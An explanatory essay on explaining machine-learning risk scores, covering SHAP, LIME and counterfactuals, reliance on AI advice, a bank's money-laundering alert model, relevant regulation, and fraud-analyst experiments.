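# What different people need explained about a machine-learning risk score, and whether explanations improve their decisions

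## Risk scores, explanations and the people who use them

A risk score is a number from a machine-learning model that expresses how likely a specified outcome is in a given case. Banks score payments for fraud, hospitals score patients for disease, and some child-protection agencies score reports of possible abuse. The scores usually come without reasons, which researchers in explainable AI try to supply. The field dates from at least the 1980s, according to Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, and has become more pressing over the past decade as models came into use in health care and criminal justice. They also criticise researchers for mostly judging explanations by internal properties, such as how few inputs would have to change to reverse an outcome, and seldom checking whether explanations improve people's decisions.

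It is hard to test whether explaining a risk score improves people's decisions. Several people may use the same score and want different things from it. The explanation also nearly always arrives with the score, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

### From a case to an alert

A model learns from past cases with known outcomes. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) describes a bank's loan model, in which a learning algorithm correlates the income, age and home address of earlier applicants with whether they repaid. The finished model uses a new applicant's details to estimate the bank's risk. Engineers choose the type of model and the data it learns from, but not the values of its internal parameters, so even they may be unable to say why one applicant scored higher than another.

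An example with twenty invented payments can show the rest. The model uses only two inputs: whether the amount is large, and whether the customer has paid the recipient before.

| Kind of payment | Risk score | Payments | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, known recipient | 0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| Large, known recipient | 0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| Small, new recipient | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Large, new recipient | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |

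The scores rank the payments, but someone has to set a threshold, the score at which a case becomes an alert for a person to examine. With the threshold at 0.5, the five large payments to new recipients become alerts. Four are fraud and the fifth is a false positive, a legitimate payment. The three frauds that scored below 0.5 are false negatives. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 doubles the alerts to ten and catches six of the seven frauds, but it also raises the number of false positives to four. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Where to set it depends on what a missed fraud costs compared with an hour of an investigator's time.

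The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, here seven in twenty, or 35%. A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often the outcome occurs. This model is perfectly calibrated on these payments. For example, one of the ten payments that scored 0.1 was fraudulent, as were four of the five that scored 0.8.

Real fraud is far rarer than 35%. Suppose the bank runs the same model on 13,000 legitimate payments and seven fraudulent ones, and the model catches frauds and misjudges legitimate payments at the same rates as before (four in seven, and one in thirteen). It will flag four frauds and 1,000 legitimate payments, so an investigator who opens an alert marked 0.8 will find fraud about once in 250 tries. The scores are no longer calibrated, even though the model hasn't changed. A payment at 0.8 is still more likely to be fraud than one at 0.4, so the scores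 can be good enough for deciding which payments to check first, even though they greatly overstate the chance of fraud.

### Who asks what of a score

The operator uses the score to decide single cases, and wants to know why a payment scored 0.8 and whether to block it. The planner uses the scores to order the work and assign staff. If the team can open only five cases a day, a threshold of 0.3 that flags more than five is no use to the planner, even if the reasons for each score are clear. The reviewer checks the model or past decisions, and wants to know, for example, why the bank blocked a customer's payment and whether it would treat a similar customer the same way.

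Zednik gives a philosophical reason to expect these people to need different explanations. Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, he treats a system as opaque to a particular person when that person lacks the facts needed to explain its behaviour. A bank teller who types in loan applications needs to know what the input fields mean, while a software engineer needs to know which internal variables to adjust. Knowing about those variables would not make the model less opaque to the teller.

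Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that one explanation per job title is not enough, because a title combines what people know with what they are trying to do. They classify knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (theory from textbooks), instrumental (skill with the tools) or personal (lived experience), and each kind can concern machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the wider social setting. Needs have three levels, with two long-term goals (understanding the model and trusting it) at the top, then seven objectives (such as justifying an action or contesting a decision), then five concrete tasks (such as judging whether one prediction is reliable).

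In their medical example, a doctor and a patient are both "end users" of a diagnostic model, and both act on its output, the doctor by recommending a treatment and the patient by accepting or refusing it. They differ in medical knowledge, so the same list of clinical factors may help the doctor but confuse the patient. People in quite different roles can also share a task. A doctor checks whether a prediction is reliable to decide how much weight to give it, and a rejected loan applicant does so to challenge the bank.

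People also move between roles. An operator who blocks a payment may later have to defend the decision to the customer, which is closer to a reviewer's job. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) discusses interviews in which people took up the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles other than their own.

The framework is a vocabulary and does not prescribe which explanation to give to whom. Suresh and colleagues tested it mainly by checking whether it could describe 58 existing papers, and it could. Of those papers, 21 dealt with justifying actions and 21 with debugging models, but only seven with contesting a decision. "Operator", "planner" and "reviewer" are still useful names for jobs, but they do not specify what explanation each job needs.

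### What an explanation can consist of

A local explanation describes why the model gave one case its score, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases. Winikoff and colleagues think a global explanation should cover both how the system works and how well, including its limits and the data behind it. They also sort local explanations by the question a user might ask: why this result, why not another, what if the inputs had been different, what would have to change to get a given result, and what could change without affecting it.

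Most answers to the "why" question use feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs and shows how far each raised or lowered it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare this list with what doctors know about flu. A reviewer can use such a list to find faults that a model's accuracy doesn't show. The paper also examines a model that sorted online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and finds that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject.

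*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a feature-attribution method that can be worked by hand on the invented payments. A large payment to a new recipient has a score of 0.8. The calculation starts from the base value, the average score before anything is known about the payment. The four kinds of payment are equally common, so the base value is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.35. SHAP then divides the remaining 0.45 between the amount and the recipient.

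An analyst can divide the score among its inputs by revealing them one at a time and tracking how the average score changes. Large payments score 0.45 on average, and payments to new recipients score 0.60.

| Order of revealing | Step for the amount | Step for the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Amount first | 0.35 to 0.45: +0.10 | 0.45 to 0.80: +0.35 |
| Recipient first | 0.60 to 0.80: +0.20 | 0.35 to 0.60: +0.25 |
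| Average (SHAP value) | +0.15 | +0.30 |

The order matters because the two inputs interact. In this model, a large amount raises the score only when the recipient is new. SHAP averages over every possible order, and the parts then add up exactly to the score (0.35 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.80). The rule comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint gain among players. Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only additive division with three properties: the parts sum to the score, an absent input gets nothing, and an input whose contribution grows when the model changes never receives a smaller share. The number of combinations doubles with each extra input, so software approximates the result, often by assuming that the inputs are independent. That assumption holds for the invented payments but is doubtful for inputs such as a person's income and home address.

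Even an exact attribution is easy to misread. A large payment to a *known* recipient scores 0.1, and the same arithmetic gives its amount a SHAP value of +0.05. A small payment to that recipient would also have scored 0.1, so an operator would be wrong to take the +0.05 to mean that a smaller amount would have lowered this score. The value is still correct, because SHAP compares the payment with the average payment, and large payments score higher on average.

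LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, instead makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, with the copies nearest the original counting most in the fit. The sum's weights are the attributions. Because the designer sets what counts as "near" by rule of thumb, the attributions need not add up to the score, as SHAP values must.

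The operator who wondered about a smaller amount wanted a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the score to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these for people subject to automated decisions. In their example, a bank turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. Ideally the explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the outcome, but it may be worth giving several. The payment that scored 0.8 would have scored 0.4 with a small amount or 0.1 with a known recipient, both below a threshold of 0.5. People can produce or read such a statement without understanding how the model works internally. However, it describes only the model, so the change might not make the payment safer or the borrower more reliable.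 Suresh and colleagues also object on political grounds. If lenders have long excluded an applicant's neighbourhood, telling the applicant to earn $3,000 more puts the burden on them, when evidence that the model discriminates might be more useful.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that important decisions should rely on models people can read, because explaining an unreadable model afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice. The invented payment model is readable because its four rows are the whole model, and they show the interaction that the SHAP values obscure. Lundberg and Lee start from the opposite premise, that the most accurate models for large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Ribeiro and colleagues note that even a simple kind of model, such as a weighted sum, is impossible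 to take in when it has hundreds of inputs. Whether a readable model improves people's judgments is a separate question, which experimenters have tested with apartment prices.

### Relying too much and too little

Overreliance is following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both are behaviors, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish the two in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, since a person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it and never notice its errors. Higher trust ratings on a questionnaire are therefore no evidence that operators rely on the model when they should.

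A risk score can be called right or wrong about a single case only when a threshold turns it into advice, such as "examine this payment". A score of 0.8 from a calibrated model isn't wrong just because the payment turns out to be legitimate, since one in five payments with that score should be legitimate.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as overreliance. The older, broader measure counts anyone whose final decision matches wrong advice, even though that person might have made the same mistake alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which counts only people who first decided correctly, then saw wrong advice and switched. If the first decision and the advice agree, researchers cannot infer reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the broad measure and ten used the approach behind the strict one. The strict measure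 is cleaner, but experimenters must collect a decision before showing the advice. An investigator who opens an alert has no chance to make that first decision, because the case is on the screen only as a result of its score. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used novices.

Counting both kinds of error doesn't show why they happen. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) attributes some of the loss to following the model too often or too seldom overall, and the rest to failing to tell the cases where the model is the better judge from those where the person is. For example, two analysts might both do best by following the model in 70% of cases. One follows it in 95%, while the other follows it in 70% but picks the wrong ones. A general warning about the model's error rate might help the first analyst, but the second needs information specific to each case, which a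 local explanation is supposed to provide.

### Three conditions, and why the middle one matters

To test whether an explanation improves decisions, an experimenter needs three groups. One sees only the case data, another sees the data and the score, and a third sees the data, the score and the explanation. The difference in decision quality between the first two groups measures the score's effect, and the difference between the second and third measures the added effect of the explanation. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) define the behavioural value of an explanation as this second difference, which is the expected quality of decisions with the explanation minus the expected quality without it, when everything else on the screen is the same. This value can be negative. The same comparison can measure the explanation's effect on minutes per case or on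 how confident people say they are.

Guo and colleagues also prove that a perfectly rational user who already has the case data and the score, and knows how they relate to the outcome, gains nothing from the usual kind of explanation, because it is calculated from that data and score. SHAP values for the payment that scored 0.8, for example, contain no new fact about the payment. If explanations help, they do so by compensating when real people overlook things, run short of time or misjudge the model. This is a reason to expect less from explanations and to measure their effect on the people who will do the work.

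Suppose operators get 60% of cases right from the data alone, 72% with the score, and 70% with the score and an explanation. A study without the score-only group would report a gain of ten percentage points from "explainable AI", even though the score added twelve points and the explanation took two away. No statistical method could recover this from the 60% and 70% alone, because the same figures would appear if the score had no effect and the explanation added all ten points.

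The slip is a live one. Two papers on fraud analysts show how the wording of a hypothesis can let it in. *How can I choose an explainer?* lists among its hypotheses that explanations improve performance over *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021)

If an explanation can pass a study's test by beating the data-only condition, the condition with data and score, or both, it could pass without improving on the score. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) avoids this problem because its second hypothesis compares the explanation only with data plus score.

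Kenny and colleagues used language models in place of human participants in an income-prediction task. The control group saw neither a prediction nor an explanation, while the other groups saw both. They concede in an appendix that such comparisons "do not isolate explanation utility from advice alone".

Three conditions are not enough, because people may respond to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Compared with no explanation, highlighting the words LIME selected raised accuracy by ten percentage points and highlighting random words raised it by seven, with overlapping margins of error.

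## Money-laundering alerts at a European bank

Banks have to monitor their customers' payments for money laundering (hiding the source of illegal income) and report suspicious activity to the authorities. In *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, Gerlings and Constantiou (2022) followed an unnamed European bank as it added a risk score to this work. Gerlings observed the project from inside, attending the team's daily meetings and collecting e-mails and chat messages. Between August 2020 and August 2021, Gerlings also held 23 interviews with people who built, checked or managed the model, or did related work. Constantiou joined after this material had been collected, to examine it as an outsider.

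The bank was testing two designs built on the same kind of model. In one, software closed the least suspicious alerts by itself. In the other, staff saw the scores and made every decision. Differences between the two in what people wanted to know therefore probably came from how the bank used the score.

### From rules to a score

The bank checks incoming payments against 70 to 100 fixed if-then rules, called "scenarios". One scenario might flag cash deposits above a set amount. Any payment that matches a scenario becomes an alert, and under the old process an investigator examined each alert by hand. These rules are easy to explain but crude. Gerlings and Constantiou cite industry estimates that 95% to 98% of alerts are false positives, that about 5% of investigated alerts lead to a suspicious activity report, and that law enforcement investigates about a tenth of those reports. At those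 rates, 1,000 alerts lead to about 50 reports and five official investigations.

The bank started its machine-learning project in 2018. It kept its existing scenarios and uses the model only to score alerts from selected, simpler ones. The model can help the bank sort these alerts, but it can't find laundering that the rules miss. The model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. A person could follow one small tree by hand, but not hundreds of them together.

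Each alert gets a score from 1 to 100 for how unusual it is. Nothing in the study suggests that the score is calibrated, although it looks like a percentage. It is also unclear what would count as a correct score, because banks rarely learn what happened to their reports. Gerlings and Constantiou point out that a bank's task is to report suspicious payments, whatever the authorities later conclude. A model built for that task would learn which alerts investigators tend to report, and would probably repeat their consistent mistakes.

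### Closing alerts or ranking them

Under design A, software closes the lowest-scoring alerts, up to a level of risk the bank's managers have accepted. Investigators never see these alerts, and their workload falls by about 20%. The remaining alerts are harder on average. One investigator welcomed the reduction because the work comes in bursts, and the bank might otherwise employ people who were busy for the first 10 to 12 days of a month and idle for the rest. The same investigator worried about having to reopen closed alerts that later turned out to belong to a larger case.

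The 20% is a saving in labour. The paper doesn't report how many suspicious alerts the software closed by mistake, though a dedicated team checked the closures during the test. Such a team can estimate design A's error rate by sampling. If it examines 300 closed alerts chosen at random and finds nothing suspicious, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all closed alerts are suspicious, because if the rate were 1%, a sample of that size would contain no suspicious alerts only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05). Sampling wouldn't explain why the software closed a particular alert.

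Under design B, capacity planners, who assign alerts to investigators, use the score to send out the most suspicious alerts first. Investigators also see the score, as a high, medium or low rating, and decide whether to close each alert or escalate it. The software does not close any alerts itself. The design is meant to shorten the time between an alert and a report to the authorities, since a bank that reports late may break the rules. Gerlings and Constantiou do not report how much time it saved, if any.

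### What each role asked

| Role | Decision | Question | Information received | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Close an alert or escalate it | Why is this score high or low? | A: nothing from the model. B: the score or rating | Reasons that relate to the customer's behaviour |
| Capacity planners | Which alerts go first, and how many staff each batch needs | What do the scores mean? Why did the software close these alerts? | A: statistics on closed alerts. B: the scores | The meaning of the scores, the model's accuracy, and reasons to give auditors |
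| Developers | How to build, test and adjust the model | Does it perform as expected? Have the data changed? | Performance measures, data statistics and test reports | A full account of why the model closed one alert and left another open |
| Model validators | Whether the model is sound enough to use | Does the logic hold, from the choice of problem to the monitoring? | Direct work with the developers | No specific gap reported |
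| Auditors and supervisors | Whether the bank met its obligations | How does the process work? Why did this alert close? | A written comment if an investigator closed it, a score if the software did | Reasons for automatic closures, and an account of the model's overall logic |

A data scientist told Gerlings that the bank meant design A to be "completely invisible to investigators". Investigators had said in many conversations that they would like to understand the model better, but the team's priority was to cut the number of alerts. One investigator defended manual work because it gives a broader picture, including where customers live and which shops they use, but was unsure what data the model had. A list of the model's inputs would have given this investigator part of what was missing. Such a list is a global explanation, and it would take far less work to produce than a separate account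 of every score.

The planners are senior specialists, often former investigators. They estimate how many alerts each batch will contain, match them to available staff and track how many each investigator closes. One planner did not know what the scores meant and could not recall any documentation about them. But when a planner heard that an update might remove the score, they said, "Don't take it away." These reactions are compatible, because a planner can put alerts in order knowing only that higher scores are usually more suspicious. The reasons behind the scores matter when an auditor asks about past closures, and planners under design A had little to offer except counts.

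Developers had by far the most information. Their monitoring tools included measures of how many suspicious alerts the model would catch at each rate of false positives, and whether incoming data had begun to differ from the training data. But a data scientist admitted that the team "might not be able to fully explain" why the model closed some alerts and not others. Gerlings and Constantiou suggest SHAP for this group, along with partial dependence plots, which show how the average score changes as one input varies. A developer doubted that these would mean much to investigators, but thought the team could produce something investigators would understand.

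The paper is least informative about the validators. They check all the bank's risk models and work with managers and a risk committee to decide how much risk this one may carry. They then examine all the choices behind the model, including its inputs and how the bank monitors it once it is finished. Gerlings and Constantiou quote no validator, so it is hard to know whether the validators were satisfied or just said less.

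Auditors and supervisors sample customers and may ask about anything from the general process to the outcome of one alert. An investigator who closes an alert writes a comment in ordinary language, but the software leaves only a score when it closes one. The paper's list of interviewees includes no auditors or supervisors, so its account of their needs comes from the staff who had to answer their questions.

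Automatic closures cause a similar difficulty for case investigators, a more advanced group who combine several alerts into one case. If the software has closed one of those alerts, they need to know why before deciding whether it belongs in the case. They would want the reason explained in the terms they use in their work, and Gerlings and Constantiou consider such an explanation harder to provide than a justification for auditors.

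### The need moves with responsibility

The main finding is that the people accountable for a decision are the ones who need it explained. Under design A, developers and data scientists are accountable for the closures, so they need detailed tools to check the model. Investigators are accountable only for the alerts they handle and can work without knowing how the model treated the others. Under design B, investigators are accountable for every closure but can't interpret the score they are shown. They therefore need the kind of reasons that only auditors and case investigators needed under design A, even though the change to the software is small.

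Gerlings and Constantiou use "liable" to describe responsibility inside the bank. The bank itself pays the fines for failing to report suspicious payments, whichever employee or program closed the alert.

This finding means that it is premature to choose an explanation method before deciding who will close the alerts. But it doesn't account for everything in the interviews. The planner who wanted to keep the score also said, "I don't have the power to decide anything", yet planners kept asking why the numbers were so low. Under design A, investigators asked about the model even though they weren't responsible for the alerts it closed. Responsibility seems to be a better predictor of whom the bank must inform than of who would like to know.

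Design A also left some people facing questions about a model they could not explain. The developers were accountable for the automatic closures and had the performance data. But a planner, who is responsible for a whole country's alert work, might have to explain a closure to an auditor with little more than a count of closed alerts. Better tools for the developers would not have fixed this, but a short written reason attached to each automatic closure might have, provided it accurately described why the model closed the alert.

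Investigators and planners showed no particular distrust of the model under either design. Researchers often justify explanations as a way to build trust, but trust was apparently not lacking here. Gerlings and Constantiou suggest that people welcomed the model because it removed dull work and didn't interfere with their own decisions. That reason fits design A better. Under design B, the worry was that investigators might trust the rating too much.

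### Hiding the score or explaining it

One investigator said of the high, medium and low ratings that "knowing about this scale absolutely influences the way I would treat an alert". Another thought that a rating might help some people decide but might also create "a mental bias". A capacity planner feared a second danger, that investigators would waste time "scratching their heads" over a high score when they could be examining the customer. That could lengthen the delay that design B was meant to shorten.

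Gerlings and Constantiou suggest that the bank could address this problem by hiding the score from investigators or by adding reasons that point them towards what is odd about the alert.

Hiding the score from investigators is easy, and planners could still use it to set the order of work. However, an investigator who receives the most suspicious alerts first may soon notice the pattern and treat the top of the list as the new "high" rating. Hiding the score would also withhold help that some investigators wanted.

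Explaining the score could save time if the reasons directed an investigator to a particular transfer or counterparty. Gerlings and Constantiou mention LIME and general measures of how much each input matters as possible methods. But these methods add no facts about the customer, and a list of influential inputs could make a wrong score more persuasive. Their paper suggests that explanations "may diminish bias", but this is a hypothesis, and it is also plausible that explanations increase bias.

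If low-rated alerts really are less suspicious, spending less time on them is a sensible way to use limited staff. The rating does harm when it leads an investigator to stop looking for information the model can't use, such as a customer's ordinary shopping habits. That harm could grow if the bank retrains its model on investigators' decisions, which are the obvious source of new labels when the authorities seldom report back. Investigators who skim low-rated alerts will find fewer reasons to report them, and the new model will be trained to treat such alerts as safe.

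The interviews don't show which option is better, because the researchers did not give investigators an explanation and then measure what they did. People at one bank described their needs for a model that was still being tested. Their remarks about bias are also self-reports, and people may not notice how a rating affects them, or may feel influenced but still reach the same decisions. Experiments with fraud analysts, who do similar work on card payments, come closer to an answer.

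### What validators and supervisors may demand

The bank's preferences matter less for reviewers, because outsiders set some of the requirements. US regulators issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* does not bind a European bank, but it describes the validator's role in detail. It defines model risk as the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output, and recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get a model changed.

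A validator's work under the guidance has several parts:

- Assessing conceptual soundness means examining the model's design, assumptions and data. Where the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened in the world.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs well as customers, products and markets change.

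Explanations are thus one of several tools for validating a model, and a validator may learn more by comparing the model with a second one. Outcomes analysis is especially difficult for money laundering because the bank can usually compare its scores only with investigators' decisions. Internal auditors have a narrower job, which is generally to assess whether the bank manages its models rigorously, without repeating the validation.

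The guidance excludes simple rule-based software from its definition of a model, so the bank's 70 to 100 scenarios would probably not need model validation, but the random forest behind them would. Adding a score to a rule-based process therefore gives reviewers a model to validate, even where it reduces investigators' work.

This is advice, not law. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bulletin from another regulator, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), withdraws the agencies' 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, so American banks no longer have separate guidance on that subject. Neither document covers generative AI, but the OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of it.

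European supervisors have addressed automatic closing more directly. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) published draft guidelines on monitoring in June 2026, which the law firm CMS describes in *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. Under the draft, firms may close alerts automatically only if the automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious or unusual activity and no other material indicator of risk. The draft also requires firms to be able to explain to supervisors a tool's role, how it works and what it produces. AMLA issued the final guidelines on 2 December 2026, according to Abbott Pugh (2026), in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*.

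That wording could be a problem for design A, in which the bank closed the lowest-scoring alerts within a level of risk that its managers were willing to accept. An alert can have an acceptably low score and still show signs of something unusual, especially when a rule has already flagged the payment. To keep such a design under the draft, a bank would need evidence that the alerts below its threshold show no such signs.

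It is less clear how much a supervisor can expect to learn about the model itself. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) notes that the draft does not demand full technical interpretability. The association, which represents payment companies, wants AMLA to confirm that firms need not obtain source code, model parameters or training data. It also complains that the draft requires "sufficient information" from outside vendors without defining the term. The bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied could ask its own developers about the model, but a firm that buys its scores from a vendor may have nobody who can answer such questions.

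### What a customer may demand

*Article 76 Processing of personal data* of the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024) allows firms to make decisions with automated processes, including AI, under certain conditions. Decisions to refuse or end a business relationship, to refuse a one-off transaction, or to change how closely the firm checks a customer require "meaningful human intervention". The customer may ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it. Neither right extends to suspicious activity reports, presumably because a launderer who learned of one could move the money. These rules apply from 10 July 2027 (Nonnemann, *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*).

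Closing an alert is not on that list of decisions, so Design A can probably continue without a person reviewing every closure. But the bank could not end a customer's account on a high score alone.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what a meaningful explanation contains. A mobile phone company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied even suggested that CK's credit was good.

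An Austrian court ordered a better explanation, but the company added nothing and the enforcement authority accepted that. CK went to court again, where an expert proposed that the company disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check the result, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's own.

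The CJEU set a different standard, under which the company must explain concisely and clearly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, since most people could not use either to contest a decision. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, although the Court did not prescribe a technical method.

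Trade secrets do not give a company a general right to refuse to explain. If it believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Under the ruling, the customer therefore gets an explanation simple enough to act on, while an official may examine material that the customer never sees. This is similar to the bank study's conclusion that people with different tasks need different explanations.

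The right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Closing an alert automatically does the customer no harm, so a claim like CK's is unlikely to arise from design A.

The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay alert to overreliance and override the system when necessary. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with suitable competence and authority. The Act also entitles a person seriously affected by a decision to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

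An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 delayed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The high-risk list includes credit assessment but does not mention banks' monitoring for money laundering, so the rules would probably cover CK's credit score and probably not the bank's alert model.

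### Written reasons for every alert

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a design intended to give investigators and auditors the reasons they lacked. A large language model recommends whether to dismiss an alert, monitor the customer or escalate the case, and writes a justification that a reviewer can check.

The system first gathers a few pieces of evidence for each alert and numbers them. These may include the rule that triggered the alert, the relevant payments, facts about the customer, the bank's policies and similar past cases. The language model must cite these numbers for its factual statements and list contradicting or missing evidence separately from supporting evidence. Another program then checks that the cited items exist and that the model's amounts and dates match them. If either check fails, the model has to try again.

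The system tests whether the cited evidence influenced the recommendation, since a correct citation does not prove that it did. It changes the case, for example by removing an important payment, then runs it again and checks whether the recommendation and the reasons change accordingly. If the model still relies on the missing payment, its original explanation was misleading. The system also turns changes that should flip the recommendation into "what if" statements for the investigator.

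Torres and colleagues tested the design mainly on simulated payment networks and on a public dataset with 20,000 synthetic alerts generated from a statistical model of a real bank's data. In the table, precision is the share of escalated alerts that were suspicious, and recall is the share of suspicious alerts that the method escalated.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.18 | 0.78 |
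| Model of the payment network | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Language model with evidence | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Full design with "what if" checks | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The full design was much more precise than fixed rules at nearly the same recall. It still failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts, so a bank could not safely close every alert that the design did not escalate. Its advantage over the network model was modest, and the language model did badly without the evidence bundle.

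The explanations improved more. With the full design, 98% of citations referred to an item that existed, compared with 62% for the language model alone. In 88% of sentences, the cited evidence contained the names and figures mentioned. When the researchers removed an important piece of evidence, the system responded appropriately 76% of the time. In the remaining cases, roughly one in four, the system's stated reasons may not have been the ones that affected its output, which is a high rate for a document an auditor might rely on.

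Investigators did not test the design. All these results come from automatic measurements on artificial data, and Torres and colleagues leave expert review and trials on real alerts to future work. A sentence can match its evidence perfectly and still be useless to someone deciding whether to report a customer. It is also not known whether investigators would look harder at the contradicting evidence or just accept the recommendation above it.

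The checks also take time and computing power, since the system may call the language model several times for one alert. Torres and colleagues suggest using a simpler score first and reserving the full process for high-risk or ambiguous alerts. At the bank Gerlings and Constantiou studied, this approach would leave out the lowest-scoring alerts, which the software closed without giving auditors a reason.

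## Fraud analysts reviewing card payments

Two experiments tested whether explanations help analysts decide which card payments are fraudulent. Sérgio Jesus and colleagues published the first, *How can I choose an explainer?*, in 2021. Kasun Amarasinghe led a team that included Jesus and published the second, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, in 2022. Both experiments used the same three professional analysts and payments to the same large online retailer. Both also had a condition in which analysts saw the risk score without an explanation, so the researchers could measure the effect of adding one.

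Companies already sell explanations by claiming that they help. Equifax's *Decoding the Black Box* (2026), for instance, advertises that factor-by-factor accounts of its fraud scores make manual review faster and more accurate. The two experiments support neither claim, and their results on the score itself differ sharply.

### The payments in the middle

The retailer's model, a random forest like the bank's, gives each payment a score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves payments that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the ones in between, plus a few that other rules flag. They therefore see mostly payments that the model doesn't clearly classify as fraudulent or legitimate, and the scores differ little.

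For each payment, an analyst can see the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's device and browser, the location of the internet connection, and the card's history. In the explanation conditions, the screen also listed the six inputs that moved the score most, with those pointing towards fraud in red and those pointing away from it in green. The lists came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a feature-attribution tool for models built from decision trees. All three used the same layout so that analysts would not favour one for its looks.

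### A sample that was half fraud

Jesus and colleagues picked the payments so that half were fraudulent. The analysts, who could only approve or decline, first reviewed 200 payments from the data alone, then 200 with the score, then 300 with each type of explanation. The table shows their results alongside those of the 2022 experiment.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per payment, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per payment, 2022 |
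|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 46 | 82% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 | 81% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 50 | 83% | 58 |

In 2021, analysts who saw the score reviewed each payment 15 seconds faster, but their accuracy fell 11 percentage points to 51%, about what they would have achieved by approving everything. Adding explanations seemed to recover six to nine of those points.

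The statistics are too weak to conclude that the score did harm and the explanations undid it. The drop from 62% to 51% has a p-value of 0.08, which means that a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time if the score had no effect. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, but Jesus and colleagues accepted values up to 0.10. None of the gains from adding an explanation to the score met even this looser standard.

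Those gains could still be real, because the team chose its sample size to detect differences of 15 points and could easily have missed one of six or nine. But the experiment cannot establish them. The published conference version of the 2022 paper nevertheless says the earlier experiment found a statistically significant increase in accuracy from explanations. The two papers therefore disagree less about explanations than the later one suggests.

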